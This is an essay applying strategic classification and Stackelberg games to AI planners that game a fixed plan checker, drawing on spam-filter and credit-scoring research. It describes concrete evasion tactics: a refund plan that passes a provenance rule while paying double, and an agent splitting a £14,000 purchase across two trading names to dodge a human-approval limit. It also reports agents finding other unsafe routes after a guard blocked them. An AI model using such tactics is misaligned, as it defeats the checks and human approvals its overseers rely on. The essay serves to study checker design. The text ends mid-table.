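# Strategic Classification and Stackelberg Games as Models of a Planner Gaming a Fixed Plan Checker

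## Why a plan checker can be studied as a game

A plan checker is a program or trained model that decides whether a plan may run. The plans come from a planner, a system that does better when its plans pass. In the simplest arrangement, the planner submits a sequence of actions, and the checker predicts their outcome and compares it with a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The plan runs only if it passes this check. Software agents that cancel flights and issue refunds already work under similar checks, and some researchers want far stricter versions for AI systems that could do serious damage.

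Two bodies of theory deal with subjects that adapt to a test. Strategic classification, a part of learning theory, studies classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort altering their own data to get a favourable decision. In a Stackelberg game, a model from economics, one side commits to a strategy and the other side sees it and then responds. The people who developed these ideas mostly had firms, loan applicants, students and spammers in mind, so applying their results to plan checkers takes some inference, and parts of that inference are shaky.

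### Inside a checker

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines the three main parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a guarantee that the system, or a plan it has produced, satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Because the guarantee is relative to the world model, it does not cover effects that the model leaves out or gets wrong.

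*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example in which a large language model writes its plan in a small formal language, as a graph of steps with conditions on the branches. Before the agent calls any tool, an automated verifier checks that every call meets the tool's stated requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys company policy. Suppose a customer wants to cancel an airline reservation. Policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking, and only after the agent has confirmed that the customer has not yet flown any leg of the trip. The draft plan looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking and cancels if there are 24 or fewer. The verifier rejects it because it never checks whether a flight has already left. The planner then receives a diagnosis, repairs the plan and resubmits it, up to a fixed number of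 tries.

This system never broke the formal policy rules on 207 tasks, while the best alternative reached 93% conformance. The plan check is not solely responsible for that result, because a second monitor inspects each tool call at run time and blocks violations whether or not the plan passed. The monitor also aborts the whole run if a tool returns something its description rules out, because the description was then wrong and any proof that relied on it is unreliable.

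Writing the specification is hard too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce the safety of such plans. On one benchmark, language models that translated ordinary English into a standard planning language got the meaning right only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. He et al. had people inspect every rule by hand, presumably for this reason.

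### What a test on ordinary plans measures

These imperfections matter more because the checker's error rate depends on who chooses the plans, so a designer cannot measure it once and accept it.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to admit promising pupils. A pupil's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' house, so the school could in theory use the book count as a predictor. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the number matters can fill an attic with books nobody reads. The correlation in the old records was real, but it came from households that had no reason to buy books to influence admissions.

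A checker's test score has the same weakness. Suppose a designer tests a checker on a large collection of recorded plans and it passes only one in a hundred of the unsafe ones. That figure is an average over plans that somebody happened to write. If a planner then submits a hundred different unsafe plans, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. This planner draws plans at random and learns nothing from rejections. A planner that uses each rejection to choose its next plan should need fewer attempts, which is one reason the cap on retries in a system like Soteria matters for safety as well as speed.

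There is some direct evidence that agents find other unsafe actions when a guard blocks one. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues warn that this evidence comes from a single study and needs replication.

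### Committing first

Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) says that a Stackelberg game requires a leader who cannot back out of a commitment and a follower who sees that commitment before moving. The follower's best response is the move that gives it the highest payoff, given the leader's commitment. Conitzer uses a small game to show what commitment changes. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

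| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader should play Up, which gives it a higher payoff than Down in either column. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower does better with Right, and the leader gets 2. Announcing Down without committing to it would not work, because the leader would be tempted to switch back to Up and the follower would expect that.

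Choosing a checker by its score on recorded plans is much like playing Up. The most accurate checker beats its rivals if the plans are fixed, just as Up beats Down if the column is fixed. Once the planner adapts its plans to the checker, a checker with a lower test score may do better.

The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice with known odds. If she plays Down 51% of the time and Up 49%, and the follower knows those odds but not the outcome of the draw, the follower still prefers Right. The leader now averages 2.49, and can get as close as she likes to 2.5 with odds closer to even. This is the formal reason to think a randomised check might beat a predictable one.

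Hardt and colleagues model classification in this form. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier $f$, which labels each input $+1$ (accept) or $-1$ (reject). The other, Contestant, holds an input $x$ and may change it to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to Contestant. If $x$ already passes, Contestant's best response is to leave it unchanged. Otherwise, Contestant moves to the lowest-cost input that passes if the cost is less than 2, and stays put if it is not. People do not calculate this precisely, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) keeps the same leader and follower but uses a payoff modelled on prospect theory, the psychological account of how people misjudge gains, losses and odds. A planner that a machine optimises against the check probably behaves more like the rational follower in Hardt and colleagues' model than most loan applicants do.

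A checker's designer can apparently be the leader without intending to be. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that who leads depends on how quickly each side adapts relative to the other. If a spam filter stays in place for many months, spammers have time to find the emails that best get past it, and the filter leads. If the operator retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to anticipate the retrained filter, and they lead. The proof doesn't depend on the operator's intentions, but it requires a large enough gap between the two speeds, a single best response for each side, and spammers whose learning method does about as well over time as the best fixed choice.

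When a designer freezes a checker at release and the planner searches or trains every day, the checker is the slow side. The planner, as the follower, also has to see what the checker has committed to, but it does not need the source code. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions, and each acceptance or rejection of a plan is such a decision.

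The argument fails for a planner that does not adapt to the checker. If a developer froze the planner before anyone built the checker, and the planner carries nothing over from one rejection to the next, then the checker's designer moves second. In that case, until somebody retrains the planner, the checker's accuracy on that planner's own plans is a fair guide to how well the checker will work.

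### From applicants to planners

The two settings line up roughly as follows.

| Strategic classification | Plan checking |
|---|---|
| Published classifier | Fixed checker, with its world model and specification |
| Applicant | Planner |
| Features on the application | The plan as written, and the effects the world model predicts from it |
| Whether the applicant deserves acceptance | Whether the plan is safe when it runs |
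| Gaming cost, such as the price of the books | What the planner gives up by altering the plan: task value, extra steps, computation |
| Unqualified applicant gets in | False acceptance: an unsafe plan passes |

Gaming cost is the least familiar entry. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer whose message links to malicious software. Deleting the link would get the message through but defeat its purpose. Similarly, a planner gains little from satisfying the checker if the easiest way to do so removes whatever made the unsafe plan useful. If a cosmetic change is enough, the check gives almost no protection.

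Strategic classification needs a different score when it is applied to plan checking. Hardt and colleagues score Jury by $\Pr[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))]$, where $h$ is the true label and $\Delta(x)$ is the input after Contestant's best response. They use the true label of the original input because buying books does not change the child's ability. But when a planner alters a plan, the altered plan is the one that runs, so the natural score for a checker is $\Pr[h(\Delta(x)) = f(\Delta(x))]$, which gives credit when the pressure to pass makes the plan safe. Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure, because one false acceptance could outweigh all of a checker's correct decisions, whereas a school that admits a few weak pupils has made only a small mistake.

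*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) distinguishes improvement, which raises both the observable features and the true attributes, from gaming, which raises only the features. Adding the missing flight check to the airline plan is an improvement. An invented case shows what gaming might look like in the same domain. One of Soteria's rules requires the refund amount to depend on data from an earlier lookup of the reservation, and the verifier tests this by tracking which results fed into the number. A plan that looks up the fare and refunds double satisfies this rule, because the rule covers where the amount came from and not how large it is, which the airline cares about. Other rules might well catch the plan.

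### Three kinds of follower

Strategic classification assumes a self-interested follower that gains only from acceptance. Hardt and colleagues set aside earlier zero-sum models because a good student and a good college both benefit when the college admits the student. Likewise, a planner and a checker both benefit when the checker accepts a safe and useful plan.

An adversary gains whenever the checker is wrong, including when it rejects a safe plan. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) measured how much accuracy an image classifier loses by training against an adversary. A classifier trained on images altered to fool it was 79.8% accurate on unaltered images, 13.3 points below the 93.1% of a classifier with ordinary training. The first classifier's accuracy was 45.5% against a full adversary and averaged 69.9% against opponents that gained from only one particular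 wrong label for each class.

Ehrenberg and colleagues also show that no opponent, whatever its incentives, is worse for the designer than an adversary who can make the same alterations. A designer who does not know a planner's incentives can therefore assume it is an adversary and still be protected. A plan checker designed this way would presumably reject more safe plans, but we cannot estimate how many more from image classification results.

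The remaining kind of follower is a search procedure with no aims, which generates many candidates and keeps whichever scores best. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate the failures that occur only when there is another agent with its own goals from those that selection alone can cause. Suppose the proxy score, which the checker assigns, equals the true score plus random error, and both parts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A plan with proxy score $m$ then has an expected true score of $m/2$. On average, the top-scoring plan of 100 random ones has a proxy score of about 3.5 and a true score of about 1.8. For 10,000 plans, the figures are about 5.4 and 2.7. More search still finds better plans here, but the overestimate keeps growing. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this *Goodhart's Curse*, in which optimising a proxy selects for cases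 where it overstates the true value, even if the proxy is unbiased on the whole.

Manheim and Garrabrant's second mechanism is worse because selection can push plans into a region where the relation between proxy and true score no longer holds, so the true score can fall as the proxy rises.

How badly a planner will game a fixed checker is disputed. TurnTrout, in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, argues that any system built to maximise a grader's output is searching for inputs that fool the grader, and he doubts that anyone will find a grading rule that withstands this search. A planner that compares three or four plans is far less likely to find one that fools the checker than a planner that searches every possible plan. But if training rewarded the planner for getting plans accepted, much of the search behind those few plans may have happened before it proposed anything.

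The kind of follower affects which defence is worth using. Limiting the number of candidates helps against blind search. Raising the gaming cost helps against a self-interested planner but not against a search whose score ignores cost. Real planners may be a mixture of these kinds, in proportions the designer often won't know.

Once everyone has responded to a published classifier, its accuracy could be slightly below its test score or not much better than guessing, depending on the cost of gaming. Hardt and colleagues call the best accuracy that any published classifier can reach after this response the strategic maximum, and they prove that a designer can get close to it for some cost functions. It is less clear how much accuracy a designer can recover without knowing the cost function, or how much secrecy, randomness and retraining add. Researchers have studied parts of this problem with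 spam filters, loan scores, airport patrols, robots that plan inside a frozen world model, and language models that train against a learned grader.

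## What a published spam filter can still detect once spammers respond to it

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues first modeled this contest as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), using spam filtering. They began with naive Bayes, then the usual method for spam filters. It scores each word by how much more common the word is in spam than in ordinary mail, and blocks a message if its total score is above a limit. A spammer who knows the scores can work out which changes bring the total under the limit with the least loss of utility. In the simplest experiment, getting a message through added 20 to the spammer's utility and each extra word subtracted 1, so the spammer would add up to 20 words.

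Dalvi and colleagues tested a spam filter against a simulated spammer, using 2,412 ordinary messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages as originally written and all 481 once the spammer added words. They then built a filter that allows for the tampering. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that one. The new filter missed 93 of the altered messages. It also let through two ordinary messages that the old one had blocked, because spam now rarely arrived unaltered and a message that looked like unaltered spam was probably legitimate. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the old filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

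This recovery depends on the operator moving last. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs. They also assume that the spammer thinks the operator is unaware of him, so he keeps trying to evade the old filter after the operator has replaced it. A checker that stays fixed after release can't be replaced in this way, so the result that applies to it is the one for the original filter, which missed all 481 spam messages.

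In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) have the filter move first. The sender sees it and then alters the mail, with a penalty that grows with the square of the size of the change. A single player represents both honest and dishonest senders, and this player wants mail delivered but gains nothing from the operator's losses themselves. They trained filters on small samples of old mail from four collections and tested them on later mail. Their best version did significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier that takes no account of gaming, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It had little advantage on a collection that covered only three months. The spammers in these collections wrote their messages before the filters existed, so the tests measure how well a filter copes with gradual changes in spam, not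 with a sender who has seen it.

### The most accurate classifier anyone can publish

Hardt and colleagues use their game of Jury and Contestant to ask how much accuracy any published classifier can keep. Inputs come from a distribution $D$. With $h(x)$ again the true label and $\Delta(x)$ the input after Contestant's best response, the payoffs are

$$\text{Jury: } \Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)=f(\Delta(x))] \qquad \text{Contestant: } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(\Delta(x))-c(x,\Delta(x))]$$

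Acceptance counts as $+1$ and rejection as $-1$, so Contestant will bear any cost below 2 to be accepted. The 2 only sets the scale, since multiplying both values and the cost of every change by ten would not change anyone's behavior.

The strategic maximum is

$$\mathrm{OPT}_h(D,c)=\max_{f}\ \Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)=f(\Delta(x))]$$

Because $\Delta$ depends on $f$, Jury has to score each candidate classifier against the response it would provoke. In the idealised game, Jury knows $D$ and $h$ and can compute this score directly. In the realistic version, Jury has only the cost function and a sample of labelled inputs that nobody has tampered with.

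### Why a threshold is enough

The main theorem covers separable costs, which have the form

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\ c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$$

Here $c_2(y)$ is what a subject must give up to look like $y$, and $c_1(x)$ is how much of that it has already given up by being $x$. In the school example, both are the price of the books in the house. A family with 50 books that wants to show 100 pays for 50 more, and a family with 100 that wants to show 50 pays nothing. A spammer gives up some of a message's usefulness, so removing the link to malicious software raises $c_2$ a lot, and adding a few harmless words barely changes it. Hardt and colleagues also require that everyone has an option that means giving up nothing more, such as staying as they are.

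Suppose Jury publishes some complicated classifier $f$. Let $s$ be the lowest value of $c_2(y)$ among all the inputs that $f$ accepts. A subject at $x$ will pay to get in if some accepted $y$ costs less than 2 to reach, and the cheapest accepted input gives the best chance of this. So the subjects who end up accepted are exactly

$$\Gamma(f)=\{x : c_1(x) > s-2\}$$

This set depends on $f$ only through $s$. If we replace $f$ with a rule $f'$ that accepts every $y$ with $c_2(y)\ge s$, the smallest value of $c_2$ among accepted inputs is still $s$, so the same subjects get in and Jury's accuracy is the same. Jury can therefore consider only thresholds on $c_2$ without losing accuracy.

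For example, suppose a school accepts only households with between 300 and 400 books, one of which must be an atlas. If an atlas costs the same as any other book, a family with 500 books can hide some of them for free, and a family with 300 can swap one for an atlas. The school therefore admits the same families it would if it only required at least 300 books.

After everyone has responded, the decision depends only on $c_1(x)$, which is how much of the costly attribute the subject had to begin with. Other features no longer affect it, however well they predicted the label in the old records. A published spam filter can still detect spam to the extent that spam differs from honest mail in ways that a spammer would lose money by changing.

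Jury now has only one number to choose, so it can try a cut-off at each labelled example and keep the one with the fewest errors. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this comes within $\varepsilon$ of the strategic maximum, with a number of examples polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. The guarantee holds for any true labelling $h$, even one that is computationally hard to learn, because Jury never has to learn $h$. By their condition, about 400,000 examples are sufficient for a 95% chance of coming within 10 percentage points. Such bounds are usually loose, so a designer would probably need far fewer.

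### A worked example

Suppose a checker scores each plan from 0 to 10. The scores of the planner's first drafts are spread evenly over this range, and a plan is safe if its original score is 5 or more. The planner can raise a plan's score without making the plan any safer, but each added point lowers the planner's utility by $k$. Acceptance raises its utility by 2, so the planner will add at most $2/k$ points to get a plan accepted.

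With $k=1$, the planner can raise a plan's score by up to 2 points. If the designer sets the threshold at 5, every plan with an original score above 3 passes, including the unsafe ones between 3 and 5, which are 20% of all plans. If the designer moves the threshold to 7, only plans that started above 5 can pass, and the error falls to zero.

With $k=0.25$, the planner can raise a plan's score by up to 8 points, so every plan passes a threshold of 5. The designer's best threshold is 10, the top of the scale, but every plan that originally scored above 2 still passes. These include the unsafe plans between 2 and 5, which are 30% of all plans.

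| Cost per point, $k$ | Points the planner can afford | Error with threshold 5 | Best threshold | Error with best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 7 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 40% | 9 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 50% | 10 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 50% | 10 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 50% | none helps | 50% |

When the cost per point is 0.2 or below, it is worthwhile for the planner to raise even plans that started near 0 to a score of 10, and no threshold beats accepting everything or rejecting everything. The check goes from perfect at 0.4 to useless at 0.2. A threshold of 5 would make no errors in any of these cases if the designer tested it on drafts that the planner had not altered. The designer also needs to know $k$ to choose the threshold, and usually won't.

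The problem at $k=0.25$ arises partly because scores have a maximum. If scores could go higher, a threshold of 13 would separate the plans perfectly. A checker that only passes or fails a plan on a list of rules also has a low maximum, because the designer can't require more of a plan than passing every rule.

Counting errors equally also makes the threshold look better than it would if letting in an unsafe plan were worse than blocking a safe one. Suppose it is ten times as bad. With $k=0.25$, a threshold of 10 gives an average loss of $0.3\times 10=3$ per plan, while rejecting everything gives a loss of only 0.5. Rejecting everything is better whenever a false acceptance is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false rejection. Dalvi and colleagues weighted their errors the other way, treating blocked ordinary mail as 10 to 1,000 times as bad as missed spam, since losing a real message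 is much worse than having to delete an unwanted one.

### When costs are not separable

Separable costs have an odd consequence, which Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2023), in *PAC-learning for Strategic Classification*, point out. Take any two inputs $x$ and $z$. Staying put is free, so $c_2(x)\le c_1(x)$ and $c_2(z)\le c_1(z)$. Adding these gives

$$[c_2(z)-c_1(x)]+[c_2(x)-c_1(z)]\le 0$$

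so at least one of the brackets is zero or negative, and a move in that direction costs nothing. But a student with 80 in maths and 95 in literature would have to work to look like a student with 95 in maths and 80 in literature, and the reverse is also true. Plans are probably like this too. One plan might take few steps but need wide permissions, another might take many steps with narrow permissions, and turning either into the other would cost the planner something.

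Hardt and colleagues give a partial answer for a subject who has several ways of faking, each with its own separable cost, and uses the one with the lowest cost. Jury can set one threshold for each way and accept only inputs that clear all of them. Any cost function on a finite set of inputs can be written in this form, but this may take as many ways as the square of the number of inputs, and the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of ways.

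Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, even approximating the strategic maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even if Jury knows every subject's true label and the cost behaves like an ordinary distance. Their proof uses only two costs between different inputs, 1.5 and 2.5. A subject will change its input at a cost of 1.5 to be accepted, but not at a cost of 2.5, so accepting one input also lets in every subject 1.5 away, deserving or not. They arrange the inputs so that Jury can do better than rejecting everyone only by solving a kind of logic puzzle known to be hard.

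I would not draw strong conclusions about a real checker from this, because the proof is about the worst case. The margin of error the proof rules out also shrinks as the population grows, so a method that always came within, say, two percentage points of the maximum would not contradict it.

Sundaram and colleagues study linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off, and let subjects differ in how much they want acceptance. If a given change is equally hard for every subject, an efficient algorithm can find the best linear classifier on the training examples, provided that every subject who should be rejected wants acceptance more than any subject who should be accepted. Without that condition, the problem is again NP-hard. A planner that values its unsafe shortcuts more than any of its safe plans would meet the condition, so it may be easier to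 compute a check for a more dangerous planner.

The threshold result also assumes that subjects choose exactly how they will look. In *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025), people choose only whether to comply, cheat or do neither, and their score then depends partly on luck. The best rule is still simple, but it may reward only a middle band of scores, or only the scores outside one, instead of every score above a threshold, because this can discourage cheating and make the remaining scores more informative.

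Penn and Patty also find that, in a model without cheating, a designer who cares only about accuracy may do best by rewarding *low* scores. This discourages people from complying, and people are easy to classify when nearly all of them behave the same way. A plan checker could likewise be perfectly accurate but useless if it led the planner to submit only unsafe plans and rejected them all.

### The Apontador experiment

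Hardt and colleagues tried their algorithm on 7,076 "tips", half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site where people review and recommend places. They kept the 15 most useful of the 60 features in the data and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

Hardt and colleagues then had to guess how costly it would be for a spammer to change each feature. They used a linear cost, $c(x,y)=\langle\alpha,y-x\rangle_+$, which multiplies the change in each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and treats a negative total as zero. Seven features have a coefficient of $-1$, so reducing them is costly. These include the numbers of web links, phone numbers and email addresses, because an advertisement with no contact details sells nothing, and the rating of the place, because fewer people read the pages of badly rated places. Four features, such as the number of followers, have a coefficient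 of $1$, so increasing them is costly. The other four, which are the numbers of words, distinct words, capital letters and tips the user has posted, have a coefficient of only 0.1. Hardt and colleagues call the values "rather arbitrary".

These guesses matter because the cost function determines how much weight the filter gives each feature, while the 7,076 labelled tips determine only the cut-off. More data will therefore not make up for a badly wrong cost function.

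To test how much a wrong guess about the cost function matters, they gave the simulated spammers a different cost function from the one the algorithm used. They added random noise to the coefficients and mixed in a penalty on the squared distance moved, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. They also varied the cost spammers would accept from half a unit to three units, where one unit allows a move of about one standard deviation in the costly direction. For comparison, they used a support vector machine trained without accounting for gaming.

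Hardt and colleagues report that their classifier, which was designed for gaming, beat an ordinary support vector machine even with a small amount of gaming and a substantially wrong cost function. They give the accuracies only as curves, which lie between 50% and 80%, and guessing would score 50% on this data. With one unit of gaming, neither classifier reached 70% at any size of error in the coefficients, so even the one designed for gaming let through or wrongly blocked more than 30% of the tips. No real spammer responded to either filter, and the "true" costs were always variations on ones the researchers had made up.

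The paper also tests hybrids, which mix the weights of the support vector machine into the assumed costs. At one extreme, the hybrid is the support vector machine with its cut-off moved to allow for gaming. Some of the mixtures were more accurate than either original method over a fairly wide range of conditions. This is perhaps the paper's most practical result for someone who already has a plan checker. Keeping the checker and requiring a higher score might recover some of the accuracy lost to gaming, if the checker produces a score and its threshold can be raised.

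### What honest subjects pay

Raising the threshold can make the planner do extra work on safe plans, which Jury's payoff doesn't count. In the worked example with $k=1$, a threshold of 7 sorts the plans perfectly, but only because the planner also spends effort raising the scores of safe plans that started between 5 and 7, which already deserved to pass.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the social burden and define it as

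$$\mathcal{B}_+(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x')\ \Big|\ y=1\Big]$$

This is the average cost that subjects who deserve acceptance would have to incur to guarantee it, whether or not they choose to do so. In the worked example, it rises from 0.4 at $k=1$ to 1.0, half the value of acceptance, at $k=0.4$. The cost per point is lower, but the designer has to raise the threshold so much further that the total cost to honest planners increases.

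Milli and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for a broad class of costs. They assume that it costs more to look more deserving and nothing to look less so. Without gaming, the most accurate rule accepts subjects who are at least 50% likely to deserve it. With gaming, the most accurate threshold is 50% or higher, and any threshold that is more accurate than the 50% rule also increases the social burden. The Stackelberg solution that Hardt and colleagues compute is the most accurate for the institution, but it also imposes the highest burden of the thresholds worth considering. Milli and colleagues think that institutions should usually choose a threshold between these two. After a disaster, for instance, an aid agency has to avoid wasting supplies on people who game its rules, but the people who most need help are also the least able to produce extra evidence.

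One proposal is to start with the ordinary threshold and raise it gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a new rule. The designer of a fixed checker can't do this, and must either impose the full burden of the higher threshold on the first day or accept a growing number of errors later.

The burden also falls unevenly. Using 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. With an assumed cost per point, creditworthy black borrowers bear a larger burden than creditworthy white borrowers, and the gap grows as the cut-off rises. Even if two groups have identical scores, a group whose cost for every change is $\kappa$ times as high has a burden $\kappa$ times as large. Among plans, the burden would probably fall most heavily on unusual safe plans, such as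 those that use a tool nobody has described properly to the checker. Their planner would have to rewrite them in more familiar terms or give them up.

The burden on honest senders can be small if their messages are far from the filter's decision boundary. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, when the penalty for changing a message was lowest, senders altered about 32 words in an average spam message and only 3 in an average ordinary one.

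### What it costs a planner to game a check

None of this work deals with AI planners, so applying it to them is an inference. The closest parallel is the spammer, whose main loss from changing a message to get past the filter is the message's purpose. For a planner, the gaming cost would be how much of its purpose a plan loses when the planner changes it to pass the checker.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy supplies, but a person must approve any purchase of more than £10,000 from one supplier. A checker adds up the orders under each supplier's name. The agent needs £14,000 of parts from a firm that trades under two names. It could cut the order to £10,000, which would pass but leave it £4,000 short of parts. It could also place two £7,000 orders, one under each name, which would pass and get it all the parts. If the checker grouped the names by owner, the agent could pass only by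 giving up some of the parts.

Gaming the checker is therefore easiest where its model of the world is wrong. If the model is right about what makes a plan unsafe, the planner has to remove that feature to pass, and the feature is often what made the plan worth proposing. If the model has a gap, the planner can keep the feature and pass by changing almost nothing. A planner that best-responds gives up as little as it can to get its plan accepted, so one such gap can matter more than any number of plans that the checker judges correctly. This holds even if costs aren't separable, but only if the planner can find the gap.

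A stricter threshold doesn't help much against a gap in the model. If the company lowers the limit to £8,000, the two orders of £7,000 still pass, while an honest order of £9,000 from a firm with one name now needs a person's approval. Thresholds work when faking gets steadily harder with distance, as it does in the worked example, and at a gap it doesn't.

Searching for a gap in the checker also takes effort, which may protect the checker for a while. But a planner that remembers a gap, or learned it in training, can use it on every later plan without searching again, whereas a spammer who deletes his link to pass the filter loses the sale each time.

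The inference also depends on what the planner gains. A planner that gained only from acceptance would have no reason to keep the unsafe part of a plan and could pass with an empty one. The risk comes from a planner that also gains from the task, and it grows with the task's value. In the worked example, doubling the value of acceptance has the same effect as halving $k$. With $k=0.4$, a threshold of 10 sorts plans perfectly when acceptance is worth 2 but lets every plan through when it is worth 4. A single threshold for all plans would probably be too strict for routine plans and too weak for those with the most at stake.

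## Committing to one check without knowing what faking costs

The best thresholds in the worked example depend on $k$, the utility the planner loses for each point it adds to a plan's score. Suppose the designer believes $k=1$ and sets the threshold at 7. If $k$ is really 0.5, the planner can add 4 points instead of 2, and the unsafe plans that started between 3 and 5, which are 20% of all plans, pass. If $k$ is really 2, the planner can add only 1 point, and the checker rejects the safe plans that started between 5 and 6, which are 10% of all plans.

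Anyone who deploys a fixed plan checker must choose the threshold before seeing how planners respond to it, so $k$ is a guess. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a designer in this position, who can commit to a classifier only once. Examples include financial regulation, where repeated attempts are impractical, and conservation, where one bad round could do a lot of damage.

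### A family of possible costs

In their model, a classifier multiplies each feature in $x$ by a weight in $\beta$, adds up the results with a constant and accepts if the total is at least zero. Changing $x$ to $x'$ costs

$$c(x,x')=\phi\big(\lVert \Sigma^{1/2}(x'-x)\rVert\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ sets the cost of changing each feature. It must be positive definite, so every change has a positive cost. The double bars denote a distance, such as ordinary straight-line distance, and $\phi$ is any function that never decreases. With $\phi(r)=\ln(1+r)$, for example, each further step of the same size adds less cost than the one before.

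Let $u_*$ be the greatest distance, measured in this way, that a subject will pay to move in return for acceptance. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that the most a subject can then add to its score is $u_*\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\beta\rVert_*$, where the star marks the dual norm, a companion measure that is the same as the original for straight-line distance. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_i$, this comes to

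$$u_*\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \beta_i^2/\sigma_i}$$

In the worked example, a subject will raise its score by at most $2/k$ through gaming. If this limit is the same for every subject and scores have no maximum, a designer who knows it can raise the cut-off by that amount and get the same accuracy as if nobody gamed the classifier. So in this model, gaming reduces accuracy only because the designer doesn't know the cost.

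The formula divides by the cost $k$, so errors in estimating it matter most when it is low. If the designer overestimates $k$ by 0.05, the planner can add 2 points more than expected when $k$ is 0.2, but only about 0.1 points more when $k$ is 1.

### How a small mistake can ruin a classifier

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld first show that a designer who guesses the cost wrong has no guarantee of accuracy without some knowledge of the data. For any two costs with different matrices, however close, and any share $q$ up to one half, they construct a population for which each cost has its own perfect classifier. Any classifier that is perfect under the first cost misclassifies a share $q$ of the population under the second, and any classifier that is perfect under the second misclassifies a share $1-q$ under the first.

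Suppose that in the worked example every unsafe plan scores 4.9 and every safe plan scores 5.1. With $k=1$, the planner can raise these to 6.9 and 7.1, so a threshold of 7 separates them perfectly. If $k$ is really 0.9, the unsafe plans can reach 7.12 and they all pass. If $k$ is really 1.1, the safe plans can reach only 6.92 and they all fail. When nine in ten plans are unsafe, the 10% drop in $k$ from 1 to 0.9 takes the checker from no mistakes to mistakes on 90% of plans.

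Real plans are unlikely to sit so close to the boundary, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also try a milder population. Half the subjects deserve acceptance and half don't, and the features of each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ around its own centre. Each centre is a distance $m$ from the midpoint between them. If the designer misjudges by $\epsilon$ how far subjects will move towards acceptance, the extra error is

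$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{\sigma}\right)-\tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m-\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m+\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. With $m=2\sigma$, a designer who knows the cost makes 2.3% errors. Misjudging the movement by one standard deviation raises this to 8%, by two to 25% and by four to 49%, which is about as good as guessing. Small misjudgements do little harm here, but $\epsilon$ depends on the inverse of the cost matrix, so one cheap feature with a slightly wrong cost can make it large. In the cases Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld plot, the extra error climbs rapidly towards one half as the number of features grows.

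Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that setting a strict threshold, on the assumption that gaming is easier than it probably is, can also fail because some of the subjects who move deserve acceptance. A threshold of 9 is right for $k=0.5$, but if $k$ is really 2, it rejects every safe plan that started between 5 and 8.

### Choosing for the worst case

Their alternative is to write down a set $\mathcal{C}$ of all the costs that seem plausible and pick the classifier whose worst result over that set is best:

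$$\min_{\beta}\ \max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ R^c(\beta)$$

$R^c(\beta)$ is the average loss after subjects respond under cost $c$. Suppose the checker's designer knows only that $k$ lies between 0.5 and 2. The planner can then add between 1 and 4 points, depending on $k$, and a threshold of 7.5 minimizes the worst-case error.

| Threshold | If $k=0.5$ | If $k=1$ | If $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20% unsafe accepted | no errors | 10% safe rejected |
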